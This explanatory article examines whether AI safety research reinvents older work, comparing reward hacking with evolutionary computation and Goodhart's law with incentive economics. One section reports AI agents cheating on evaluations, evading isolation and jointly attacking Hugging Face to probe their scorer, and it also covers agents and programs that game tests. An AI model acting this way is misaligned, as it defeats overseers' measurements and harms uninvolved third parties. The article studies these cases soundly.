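# Charges that AI safety research reinvents earlier work without citing it

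## What the charge says and how to test it

Researchers in several older fields complain that artificial intelligence (AI) safety research presents as new what their fields had already established. This complaint, the reinvention charge, also has supporters within AI safety. Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, began a series of forum posts in February 2023 with *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*. He wrote in a later post that the AI safety interpretability community "has reinvented, reframed, or renamed several paradigms".

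Interpretability is the attempt to find out what goes on inside a neural network. Casper meant a small community whose members mostly work at a handful of organisations and know one another personally. Many of them pursue mechanistic interpretability, which according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) aims "to completely specify a neural network’s computation". Casper's examples included two vocabularies for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. By his count, only four of the 21 subsections in a survey of interpretability he co-wrote in 2022 consisted in significant part of work from the safety community. He added that he had often heard people there advise junior researchers to read little and dive into projects. The count depends on how he and his co-authors divided up their own survey, and the advice is hearsay, so neither shows how much work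 anyone duplicated. On a podcast with Daniel Filan in May 2023, he put the point more gently. He thought the community was "a little bit too eager" to start things and sometimes rename them, but that much of its work was very good and the extent of its isolation was "probably debatable".

In 2024, an Ericsson employee made a broader version of the charge in *Alignment Gaps*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He compared four topics in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values) with academic research he considered close to them. He concluded that alignment preprints, papers that researchers put online without waiting for peer review, often fail to cite highly relevant peer-reviewed work when that work does not use alignment terminology. As a result, he wrote, researchers risk repeating work, miss the chance to build on existing science, and deny credit to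 the people who earned it.

The evidence for that "often" is limited. The author drew his topics from an introductory course, called his literature search quick, and labelled the result an "informed guess" with a bias towards formal methods. He also named an exception, a preprint on cooperative AI that he thought covered the older literature well. He argued that the older research was relevant to alignment problems but declined to show in detail how it would help solve them, so the first two harms remain possibilities. A reader can check for the third by looking at a paper's bibliography.

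### AI safety research

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm, and many worry chiefly about the largest-scale harms. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) reviews techniques for preventing catastrophic risks from highly capable general-purpose systems. It distinguishes training and design methods that make a system safe from monitoring, adversarial evaluation and governance, which limit the damage if the system is still imperfectly aligned. The field took shape largely outside university departments. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000. According to the EA Forum, in March 2009 he also founded LessWrong, a community blog about rationality where many alignment researchers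 now discuss their work. A few established academics took up the subject early. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised one of its best-known thought experiments in a 2003 paper, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley in 2016. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that most other academics wrote the field off as "very fringe" until quite recently.

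AI safety research is now done at AI companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, at non-profit institutes such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, and increasingly at universities. Much of the non-profit funding comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor that Transformer names and also Transformer's own main funder, has put more than $205 million into the area since January 2024. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, grew roughly twentyfold in three years. The work itself also varies. *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* (Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett, 2026) lists capability evaluations, risk assessment, control and policy among the things that safety people do instead of alignment proper. A charge that is true of one part of the field may therefore be wrong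 about another. Similar charges are still being made. Researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle human language, complained that the many trainees who recently entered mechanistic interpretability tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods.

### Some machine-learning vocabulary

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers. Its developers set those numbers by training, in which a program runs the network on examples, the *training data*, and adjusts the numbers a little at a time to improve a measured quantity called the *objective*. For a network that labels photographs, the objective might be the rate of wrong labels, which training pushes down. Other systems learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. They receive a *reward*, a score for what they do, such as points in a game, which training pushes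 up. When a network processes an input, each of its units computes a number called its *activation*. People who study the inside of a network mostly study activations and how they affect one another.

Developers usually check a trained network on a test set, which consists of examples they kept out of training. As Casper pointed out to Filan, a good test result does not mean that the network is sound, and relying on it can reinforce biases in the data. One reason is that the test examples usually come from the same source as the training data, which may differ from the data the network receives in use. This difference is called *distribution shift*. It occurs, for example, when a network that learned to recognise pedestrians in daytime photographs is used at dusk.

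### Rediscovery, renaming, omission and reframing

Casper's three verbs describe different acts, and a missing citation is a different matter again. The charge tends to run them all together.

Independent rediscovery means reaching a known result without knowing of the earlier work, so it involves no bad faith. *Alignment Gaps* allows for this, saying that some authors "may simply be unaware" of related research. Casper counted himself among those at risk. He told Filan that nobody can read the whole machine-learning literature, and that someone who follows the safety part will mostly come across what other safety researchers are discussing. Rediscovery wastes effort, though perhaps not all of it, since two groups that reach a result separately give others some extra reason to trust it.

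Renaming is giving a new name to something that already has one, whether or not the person doing it knows the old name. Casper did not think renaming was bad in itself, and he gave an example where having two vocabularies had helped. Turing machines and the lambda calculus are very different formal descriptions of computation, but they "got us to the same place", as he put it, and studying both arguably produced richer insights than studying either alone would have. He worried that people who work on the same thing under different names may stop finding each other's papers. Keyword searches miss papers for this reason, which is why *Alignment Gaps* puts so much emphasis on terminology.

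A missing citation is weak evidence about what a paper's authors knew. They may have read the older work, judged it different and left it out by accident. The researchers behind causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of what a network computes, gave that account when a reader asked about a missing reference. Older work can also be neglected even when it is cited. Casper conceded to Filan that some of the safety papers he had in mind do cite the older literature. In those cases, he objected that people discussing the papers give more attention to a technique from within the community than to comparable ones from outside. Counting references would not detect that kind of neglect.

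Authors sometimes know an idea well and deliberately restate it in other terms. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, an essay by an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, describes this practice. By "ontology" he means a community's stock of basic concepts, and by "ML" machine learning. He writes that alignment researchers tried for years to recast their concepts so that mainstream machine-learning researchers would understand them, and he names one of his own papers as an example. He now thinks this was worth much less than he had believed, because it took a lot of work and sometimes left the alignment researchers more confused. Such reframing complicates the reinvention charge, because when authors choose words to resemble those of an older field, a reader from that field may well see an old idea reworded, while the authors believe they have translated a new one.

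The essay also partly defends new vocabulary. Its author argues that even "giving an AI an instruction in natural language" fitted badly into a framework where people were supposed to specify goals by writing reward functions. If he is right, new terms sometimes name things the older field had no place for. He still credits mainstream researchers with pushing alignment researchers to be more precise and "more grounded in the existing literature".

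### Priority, identity, credit and cost

Because these acts differ, one verdict of "reinvented" or "original" will rarely do. Four questions do better.

Priority depends on whether the older field published the idea before the safety paper presented it. Checking this requires the earliest public statement from each field, which for safety research may be a forum post that appeared well before the paper. A date also means little until it is clear exactly what it refers to.

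So testing the charge requires asking whether the two ideas are the same. Two names can stand for one mathematical object, but two papers can also solve the same problem by different methods, or bear only a loose resemblance. One commenter on *Alignment Gaps* felt that the post was sometimes like asking a paper on human psychology why it had not cited one on mice. He allowed that psychologists who study people should know that research on mice exists, but said that not every paper needs a paragraph on it. The opposite extreme is the reduction claim, that some AI risk concept "is just" an older concept. A fair way to test whether two ideas are the same is to take a result or a method from the older field and see whether it carries over unchanged. If it relies on an assumption that fails in the new setting, the ideas are at most partly the same.

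Credit concerns what the safety paper did with the older work. In reply to the comment about mice, the *Alignment Gaps* author said that researchers should search briefly under similar keywords, though he does not want them to cite everything of general relevance. If they find something close, they can mention it, mention it and argue that it does not apply, or either use it or show what concrete problem it fails to address. A single sentence can often meet this standard. In his view, a citation also lets other people relate one line of work to another.

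Harm is the hardest of the four to establish, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Good evidence would be an experiment whose outcome older results had already settled, a known failure that safety researchers repeated, or a usable method that they took up years late. The existence of a large neglected literature is not enough. When Filan asked Casper what insights the safety community was missing, Casper pointed to alternatives to one published technique, then fell back on the general principle that researchers should draw on all relevant sources. Neglect can also harm earlier researchers, who lose recognition, even where the later research would have gone the same way. If Casper is right about Turing machines and the lambda calculus, separate lines of work occasionally bring a gain.

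An invented case shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a 2022 safety paper presents an alarm that monitors a network's activations for signs of distribution shift, and does not mention a statistician's 1985 paper on alarms for drifting factory gauges. The 1985 method follows one gauge at a time and fails on the thousands of activations in a network, so the safety researchers would have had to build their own alarm anyway.

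They pass on priority, because nobody had published an alarm of their kind before. They pass on identity, because the two methods share little besides their purpose, and on cost, because they wasted no work. They fail on credit, because they don't tell readers that statisticians had been detecting drift for decades. One sentence explaining why the gauge method does not apply would have fixed this. If the 1985 paper had instead described the same alarm, already able to handle thousands of readings at once, they would fail on all four. The gap in the bibliography would be the same, but they would have spent their time rebuilding something they could have looked up.

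## Specification gaming and evolutionary computation

A system games its specification when it satisfies the letter of an objective but defeats its purpose. If the objective is a reward signal, safety researchers usually call this reward hacking. Researchers in evolutionary computation, who solve problems by imitating natural selection, had run into such behaviour by 1994, about six years before Yudkowsky founded his institute. Evolutionary computation therefore has priority. The harder questions are how much of the later safety work is the same and whether safety researchers credited the earlier work.

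### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, each stored as a string of numbers or instructions called its genome. *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) described the usual cycle. The program builds each candidate from its genome, scores it, and makes new genomes from those of the best scorers by copying them with random changes or combining parts of several. Over many rounds the scores should rise. The programmer chooses the scoring rule, called the *fitness function*, to stand for the goal. For a walking robot, it might be the distance the robot covers before it falls.

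An evolutionary algorithm selects candidates only by their scores, so a candidate that scores well by an unintended route leaves as many offspring as one that does what the programmer intended. The unintended route is also often easier to find, since, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, exploiting a loophole in the measure is often simpler than achieving the desired outcome. For example, a tall body can cover ground by falling over, which is simpler than coordinating several joints to walk.

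### Falling creatures, an accidental radio and organisms that played dead

Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks at Thinking Machines, a computer company. A small neural network drove each creature's joints and evolved along with its body. On land, a creature's fitness was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion. According to Lehman and colleagues, he got tall, rigid creatures that turned their height into speed by toppling over, and some of them somersaulted to keep going. He stopped this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed. In the water, creatures reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts, because the simulator's errors accumulated during fast motion and gave them free energy.

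Evolution can also exploit the measure that replaces a bad one. Krcah, a later researcher, bred creatures to jump. He first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. This produced a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole, which kicked off and fell head first, swinging its foot high into the air without jumping.

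Sims had warned in print that any bugs in the simulation "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming, the branch of evolutionary computation that evolves computer programs, quotes the warning. The failures mostly served as entertainment, and Sims's web page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* mentions a reel of bloopers.

In the second case, described in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Bird and Layzell ran an evolutionary algorithm on a physical circuit that was supposed to produce a steady, repeating signal for keeping time. The evolved circuit got its signal by picking up regular radio emissions from a nearby computer, so it would presumably have failed in a room without that computer. A Boing Boing report, *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002), adds that the experimenters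 found the antenna, a long track on the circuit board, only after exhaustive testing.

Bird and Layzell were interested in how evolution produces new senses, and they did not present their circuit as a failure. They counted it as only the second physical device they knew of whose sensors had arisen by a process like biological evolution, and they argued that no simulation could have produced it. A safety researcher sees the same circuit as an example of a gap between objective and intent, so the two fields can draw different lessons from it.

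In the third case, the organisms behaved differently when tested. Charles Ofria of Michigan State University worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. Organisms that perform certain computational tasks run faster and so replicate faster. To study the organisms' robustness to harmful mutations, Ofria tried to hold replication speed constant. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

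Replication rates stayed flat for a while and then began to climb. Ofria discovered that he had been supplying the same inputs in every test, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. They seemed dead in the test but multiplied quickly outside it. The organisms didn't need to know they were being tested, because any mutation that happened to halt replication on those inputs saved its carrier from deletion and so spread.

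Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as in the normal environment. That helped, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up replication. One that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could then replicate faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates down each line of descent and removing, as the experiment ran, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. This replaced the separate test, which organisms had been able to pass by behaving differently in it.

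### From oral tradition to print

Stories like Ofria's circulated for years by word of mouth, at conferences and as comic relief in talks. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for them to the mailing lists of digital evolution researchers, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author, so the accounts are first-hand. The organisers sorted the anecdotes into four groups. Only two concern gaming, one covering fitness functions that failed to capture the goal and the other covering bugs that evolution exploited. The other two cover legitimate solutions that surprised the experimenters and similarities to living things.

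The organisers call their collection "greatest hits", so it cannot show how often gaming happens. Based on experience, they think the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. They suggest surveying practitioners as a next step.

They also claim, too strongly, that the phenomenon is common knowledge among experienced researchers but "nowhere to be found in the academic literature". Sims's warning was in print, and their own bibliography includes a 1999 conference paper by Mansanne and colleagues titled *Evolutionary algorithms as fitness function debuggers*. In their introduction, they say more carefully that some such results had been published and most had not. They argue convincingly that most went unpublished because researchers report the final successful experiment and leave out the exploits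 they patched on the way, which usually had little to do with their research question. A safety researcher who searched the literature before 2018 would have found only part of what evolutionary computation researchers knew.

### What the safety papers cited

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists reward hacking as one of five research problems. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess and might close its eyes. The first paragraph of the section on reward hacking notes that genetic algorithms often produce unexpected but formally correct solutions, describes an evolved radio, and cites Bird and Layzell and a 1997 work by Adrian Thompson. Thompson was known for evolving a circuit to tell two signals apart, which worked only at the temperature of his laboratory. Sims does not appear among the paper's 170 references.

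"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the paper that later researchers cite most readily for reward hacking, credits earlier work, so the reinvention charge fails against it on that point. Its description of the field is easier to criticise. Amodei and colleagues wrote that less prior work existed on wrong objectives than on some of their other problems, and that the focus so far had been "predominantly theoretical". That description fits the mathematical papers they reviewed on agents that tamper with their own reward, but not evolutionary computation, where researchers had been finding and patching such exploits in practice for two decades. The paper uses a circuit that evolved into a radio as an illustration, but does not discuss how the older field dealt with such cases. Much of that knowledge was unpublished in 2016, so the omission is partly excusable.

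Later in 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, published one of the best-known examples. They had trained an agent to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and it drove in circles, repeatedly hitting the same targets, instead of finishing the race. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) cites this example and the collection by Lehman and colleagues together, as sources for the same kind of failure.

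*Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018) gave the older field its most generous treatment. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, merged several lists into one and asked readers to send in more examples. Her post appeared in April 2018, a month after the collection by Lehman and colleagues, and Longterm Wiki's copy of the post links to that collection in its opening sentence. The entries that Mind Matters (2018) quoted from her list include the falling creatures, dated 1994. The list held about 60 examples by 2020, according to DeepMind (2020).

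Some later writers have again left out the older sources. The textbook chapter on reward hacking in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the problem is older than modern deep reinforcement learning, but the earliest work it cites there is *Concrete Problems*. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which tests criminological theories on AI models, also starts from the 2016 paper and says that reward hacking has been recognised as a practical AI safety problem "for a decade". That wording is defensible, since there was hardly a field of AI safety before then. Readers who look up *Concrete Problems* would still find the radio, but those who stop at the citation would conclude that the idea began in 2016.

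### Patches and general causes

Evolutionary computation had many examples of specification gaming and practical fixes for it, but little theory of when it occurs. Researchers usually rewrote the fitness function after each exploit. Lehman and colleagues' general advice is to distrust one's own fitness function, look for loopholes as an adversary would, and watch what the evolved solutions actually do.

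In a few cases, researchers in the field went beyond anecdotes. They worked out that evolved programs tend to fill up with useless code because random mutations are less likely to harm a program that is mostly junk, so its offspring keep their fitness. Selection can therefore favour robustness, which the programmer never asked for, over improvement. Exploits could also be useful. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software for braking aircraft on a carrier deck, and it earned perfect scores by creating forces so large that the simulator recorded them as zero. His experiment led to ideas about using evolution to find software bugs, which contributed to a research area called search-based software engineering.

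Amodei and colleagues argued more generally that bad objectives have common causes and are not just individual designers' mistakes. For example, a robot that perceives its task imperfectly can earn reward only for what it perceives, and a more complicated system has more places for a loophole. They also proposed general remedies. One was to make the reward function an agent that searches for situations the system rates highly but a human would rate poorly. Another was to plant vulnerabilities as trip wires, so that an attempt to exploit them raises an alarm. These ideas were preliminary, but Amodei and colleagues were studying gaming itself, whereas most of the evolutionary researchers had treated it as an obstacle to other research. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) later gave what they call the first formal definition of reward hacking, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*.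 Even so, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* finds that the literature still lacks "a theory of when and why this happens".

If safety researchers lost anything by neglecting the older work, it was most likely in automated program repair. GenProg, a system from 2009, evolves fixes for faulty programs and scores them by how many tests they pass. Given a faulty sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests accepted as sorted. In another experiment, one candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score. *Scalable agent alignment* distinguishes reward gaming, which exploits a badly written reward, from reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes the reward, and GenProg had done both by 2013.

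Coding agents built on language models can also game their tests. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark, gives them tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so that an agent can pass every test only by breaking a rule. Anyone who knew the GenProg results should have expected trouble from systems trained to pass tests, but they might not have known how to prevent it. GenProg's users fixed the tests or banned particular behaviours one at a time, and a programmer who had never heard of GenProg would probably do the same. Neglecting the earlier work seems to have done little harm in this case, though some people may have missed a warning.

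### Systems that reason about their evaluator

By 2026 specification gaming had begun to interfere with the measurement of AI systems. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June METR (2026) reported three very different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how the evaluators treated attempts they classed as cheating.

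| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. R&D World reported that METR also detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had previously evaluated. An evolutionary researcher would recognise the problem, since a high score had always been weak evidence that a creature could walk. Sims could watch his creature fall over, but METR had to decide which attempts were cheating. Discarding those attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate.

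In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated with one another, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. Redwood Research estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

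In their written reasoning, the agents described how they thought OpenAI would grade them, and some of these ideas were wrong. They had inferred from the paper describing the benchmark that the scorer would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. As far as the investigators understood, OpenAI had not implemented that check. Ofria's organisms could not have made this mistake, because they adapted to his test only as it deleted the ones that failed over many generations, and a check that did not exist could not have affected them. An agent that reasons about its evaluator can act on a guess before it receives any score, look for more information outside its task, and share what it finds with other agents. This can harm people who have nothing to do with the test, a risk that the toppling creatures did not pose.

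Safety researchers had anticipated parts of this without reference to Ofria's case, which was hardly in print. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test environments, including one for how an agent behaves when its supervisor is absent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) has a section on "situationally-aware reward hacking", meaning exploitation by a system that knows facts about its own situation. These ideas only partly overlap with those of the older field. Organisms that behave differently under test are an old result, but Ofria's remedies worked on a population that had no model of him and could not change its behaviour by reasoning about what he would do next.

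The evidence about July also has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Written reasoning still lets investigators look for motives, which Ofria could not do. METR had meanwhile documented 44 incidents in which agents faked results, escaped test environments or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts to have access to the models and their training data so they can find the causes of the worst incidents.

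## Goodhart's law and the economics of incentives

Economists and management scholars have studied the human version of specification gaming since the 1970s. They asked what happens when an employer or a government rewards something it can measure instead of what it wants, and by 1991 two economists had worked out when an employer does better to offer no bonus. Safety researchers usually discuss the problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure used as a target tends to stop being a good measure. Some credited the economic research in detail, while others cited little beyond the origin of the slogan.

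### Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England when central banks began setting targets for the growth of money, relying on past statistical relationships between money and the rest of the economy. In an account that a central-banking blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), he recalls that these relationships broke down most severely for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line". His claim was narrower than the later, familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", because it concerned the statistical relationships that policymakers use and did not depend on anyone cheating. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*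 (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the later wording to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin on accountability.

Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social reforms, was more concerned with how people respond to indicators. He argued that the more heavily officials rely on a quantitative indicator, the more it attracts corruption and distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, write that Campbell arguably came before Goodhart. That depends on which of Campbell's articles one counts, since they quote his law from a 1979 article, but Gao and colleagues find some of the key ideas in one from 1969.

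Steven Kerr, a management scholar, described the problem inside organisations. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) updates an article he first published in 1975. One of his examples is an insurance company that counted returned cheques and letters of complaint to measure how accurately its staff paid surgical claims. New employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" because policyholders complained about underpayments but not overpayments.

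Kerr suggested four causes. Managers like simple, objective criteria, and they notice some parts of a job more easily than others. Some managers are hypocrites who want the behaviour they deplore, and others put fairness or morality ahead of efficiency. Kerr had no formal model. Reviewers disliked his tone so much that the journal published the 1975 article only because its editor broke a tie.

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, also objected to Kerr's word "folly". They argued that organisations often have to serve contradictory goals, and may then have good reason to reward one thing while hoping for another. If so, a gap between what an employer rewards and what it wants does not prove that the employer made a mistake, and a more exact theory was needed to tell when it had.

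### Why a fixed wage can beat a bonus

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. Economists at the time treated a bonus as a trade-off, because it makes an employee work harder but also exposes the employee to bad luck. This did not explain the fixed wages. Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that most jobs contain several tasks, so a bonus for one draws attention away from the others. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores had made this argument informally, expecting teachers to drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

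In the simplest version of the model, an employee (the *agent*) puts effort $t_1$ into a task that the employer (the *principal*) can measure and $t_2$ into one that the employer cannot. The effort costs the agent $C(t_1,t_2)$ and brings the principal a benefit of $B(t_1,t_2)$. The principal sees only $x = t_1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random error with variance $\sigma^2$. The principal pays a wage of $\alpha x + \beta$, where $\alpha$ is the bonus rate and $\beta$ is the fixed part of the wage.

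The agent works on each task until a little more effort would cost as much as it earns. Since the unmeasured task earns nothing, the agent does only as much of it as he or she is willing to do unpaid. The principal anticipates this and chooses the bonus rate that makes the two of them best off in total, after subtracting the cost of effort and the cost of the risk that the agent bears. If the agent does some of both tasks, the best rate is

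$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

where $r$ is the agent's dislike of risk and the subscripts on $B$ and $C$ mark derivatives. $B_1$, for instance, is the benefit of slightly more effort on the measured task. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the amount of effort that the agent withdraws from the unmeasured task for each extra unit on the measured one. The numerator is therefore what the principal gains on one task minus what the principal loses on the other, and the denominator shrinks the bonus when the measure is noisy.

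If the two tasks make each other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the principal should pay a larger bonus than otherwise. If they compete strongly enough, the best bonus is zero or negative, even when the measure is perfectly accurate. The model therefore supports Kerr's complaint in some jobs and Boettger and Greer's defence in others.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme case, a homeowner hires a builder. The homeowner can check whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail, and a careless job is worth nothing however quickly it is done. The builder is content to work up to a certain number of hours and does not mind how they are split between speed and care. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best contract then includes no bonus, even if the builder does not mind risk.

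Suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between a measured and an unmeasured task and does not mind how they are split, and the value to the principal is twice the smaller number of hours. On a fixed wage, the agent will agree to an even split, which yields 2 × 5 = 10. If the principal then adds a bonus of one penny for each hour on the measured task, the agent loses a penny for every hour spent on the other task. The agent therefore spends all 10 hours on the measured task, and the value falls to 2 × 0 = 0. A bonus of £100 an hour would have the same effect. Even a penny is enough because the agent had no preference between the tasks. An agent who enjoyed the unmeasured task would give up fewer hours of it for a penny, and the general formula covers such cases.

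The principal can also change the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that an employer with two workers should put the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job and the rest into the other, then pay strong incentives only in the first. Two workers with 10 hours each, one on each task, would yield 20, and no bonus could pull hours away from the unmeasured task. An employer can also restrict what workers do on the side, which matters most when it cannot measure their main work. In support, Holmstrom and Milgrom cited research on electronics companies, which found that difficulty measuring individual salespeople's results best predicted that a company would employ its own sales force instead of using independent agents.

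### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Safety researchers had a guide to this literature by April 2018, when *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) openly borrowed from economics and law. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote it with Gillian Hadfield, who taught law and economics at the University of Southern California. They argued that reward functions are incomplete for reasons similar to those that prevent contracts from covering every circumstance. Neither lawyers nor AI designers can foresee every contingency, and careful drafting and engineering both cost money. Courts cannot verify some facts, and designers have no known way to teach a system some goals. They concluded that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should look for the best incomplete reward instead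 of trying to write a perfect one.

They also applied Holmstrom and Milgrom's model directly. The designers of a self-driving car can easily reward it for arriving quickly but cannot easily reward it for accommodating other drivers, so they may do better to reward speed less strongly than they could. In some cases, a designer should leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield described two ways in which the comparison fails. First, employees have interests of their own before anyone hires them, whereas designers give an AI system its goal. In their view, a conflict of interest still arises as soon as the reward differs from what people want. Second, people have law, custom and conscience to fill the gaps in a contract. A person hired to move boxes would walk round a vase even if the contract did not mention it. A robot imagined by Amodei and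 colleagues, which earns reward for moving boxes, has no such norms to draw on and knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjectured that any robust solution will need AI systems that can consult these outside norms, but they offered this as a research agenda and did not build or test anything.

### A theorem about what the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked how much harm an incomplete objective can do. In their model, a person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the robot can always increase one attribute by giving up some of another. Each attribute has a minimum value, and the robot continues making these trades until its objective is as high as possible.

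Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest value. The proof is that if a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, raise an included one and score better, so the process would not have settled.

This need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the two conditions under which the person's loss has no limit. The first is, loosely, that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true where each attribute brings diminishing returns. The second is that at least one missing attribute can fall low enough.

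Their example of a system that recommends content shows the difference. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best outcome is 5 for each attribute, a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, a system that maximises the sum of revenue and engagement raises each of them to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1. The designers lose almost a third of the possible value. Their loss could be unlimited only if diversity or well-being could fall without limit.

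The first theorem describes the same mechanism as the ten-hour example, in which effort shifts away from whatever earns no reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this mechanism in employees thirty years earlier, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not cite them. However, they present their model as a principal-agent problem and cite Kerr, several economists on incomplete contracts, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, so a reader can easily find the older field through their bibliography.

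Holmstrom and Milgrom looked for the best contract with an agent whose pay the principal can adjust and who tires, which limits the damage the agent can do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked a new question, which was what happens when a machine pursues a fixed objective for as long as it can, by any method. One of their remedies is to replace the objective at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that the person currently values most relative to the resources they use up. They proved that this keeps improving the person's situation until the most valued attributes matter equally, provided that the machine wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than the person can react.

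### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant classify the ways a measure can fail. Their taxonomy began as a forum post by Garrabrant in December 2017. They imagine a regulator who cannot observe the goal directly, so selects whatever scores above some threshold on a measure. The table lists their four variants of Goodhart's law. The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on.

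| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its error | A basketball team that picks players by height alone gets some who are tall but not very good |
| Extremal | Extreme scores lie outside the range in which the measure tracked the goal | A wind gauge reads too low above its design limit, so its highest readings understate the damage to expect |
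| Causal | Someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between measure and goal | A teacher raises pupils' grades, which teaches them nothing |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | In a story about colonial India, officials pay for dead cobras and people breed cobras to collect the money |

The regressional and extremal variants do not require anyone to respond to the measure, so the theory of incentives explains little about them. Distinguishing them from cases like the cobra breeders is useful because the remedies differ. More observations of high winds would fix the gauge's readings, but more data would not stop people from breeding cobras.

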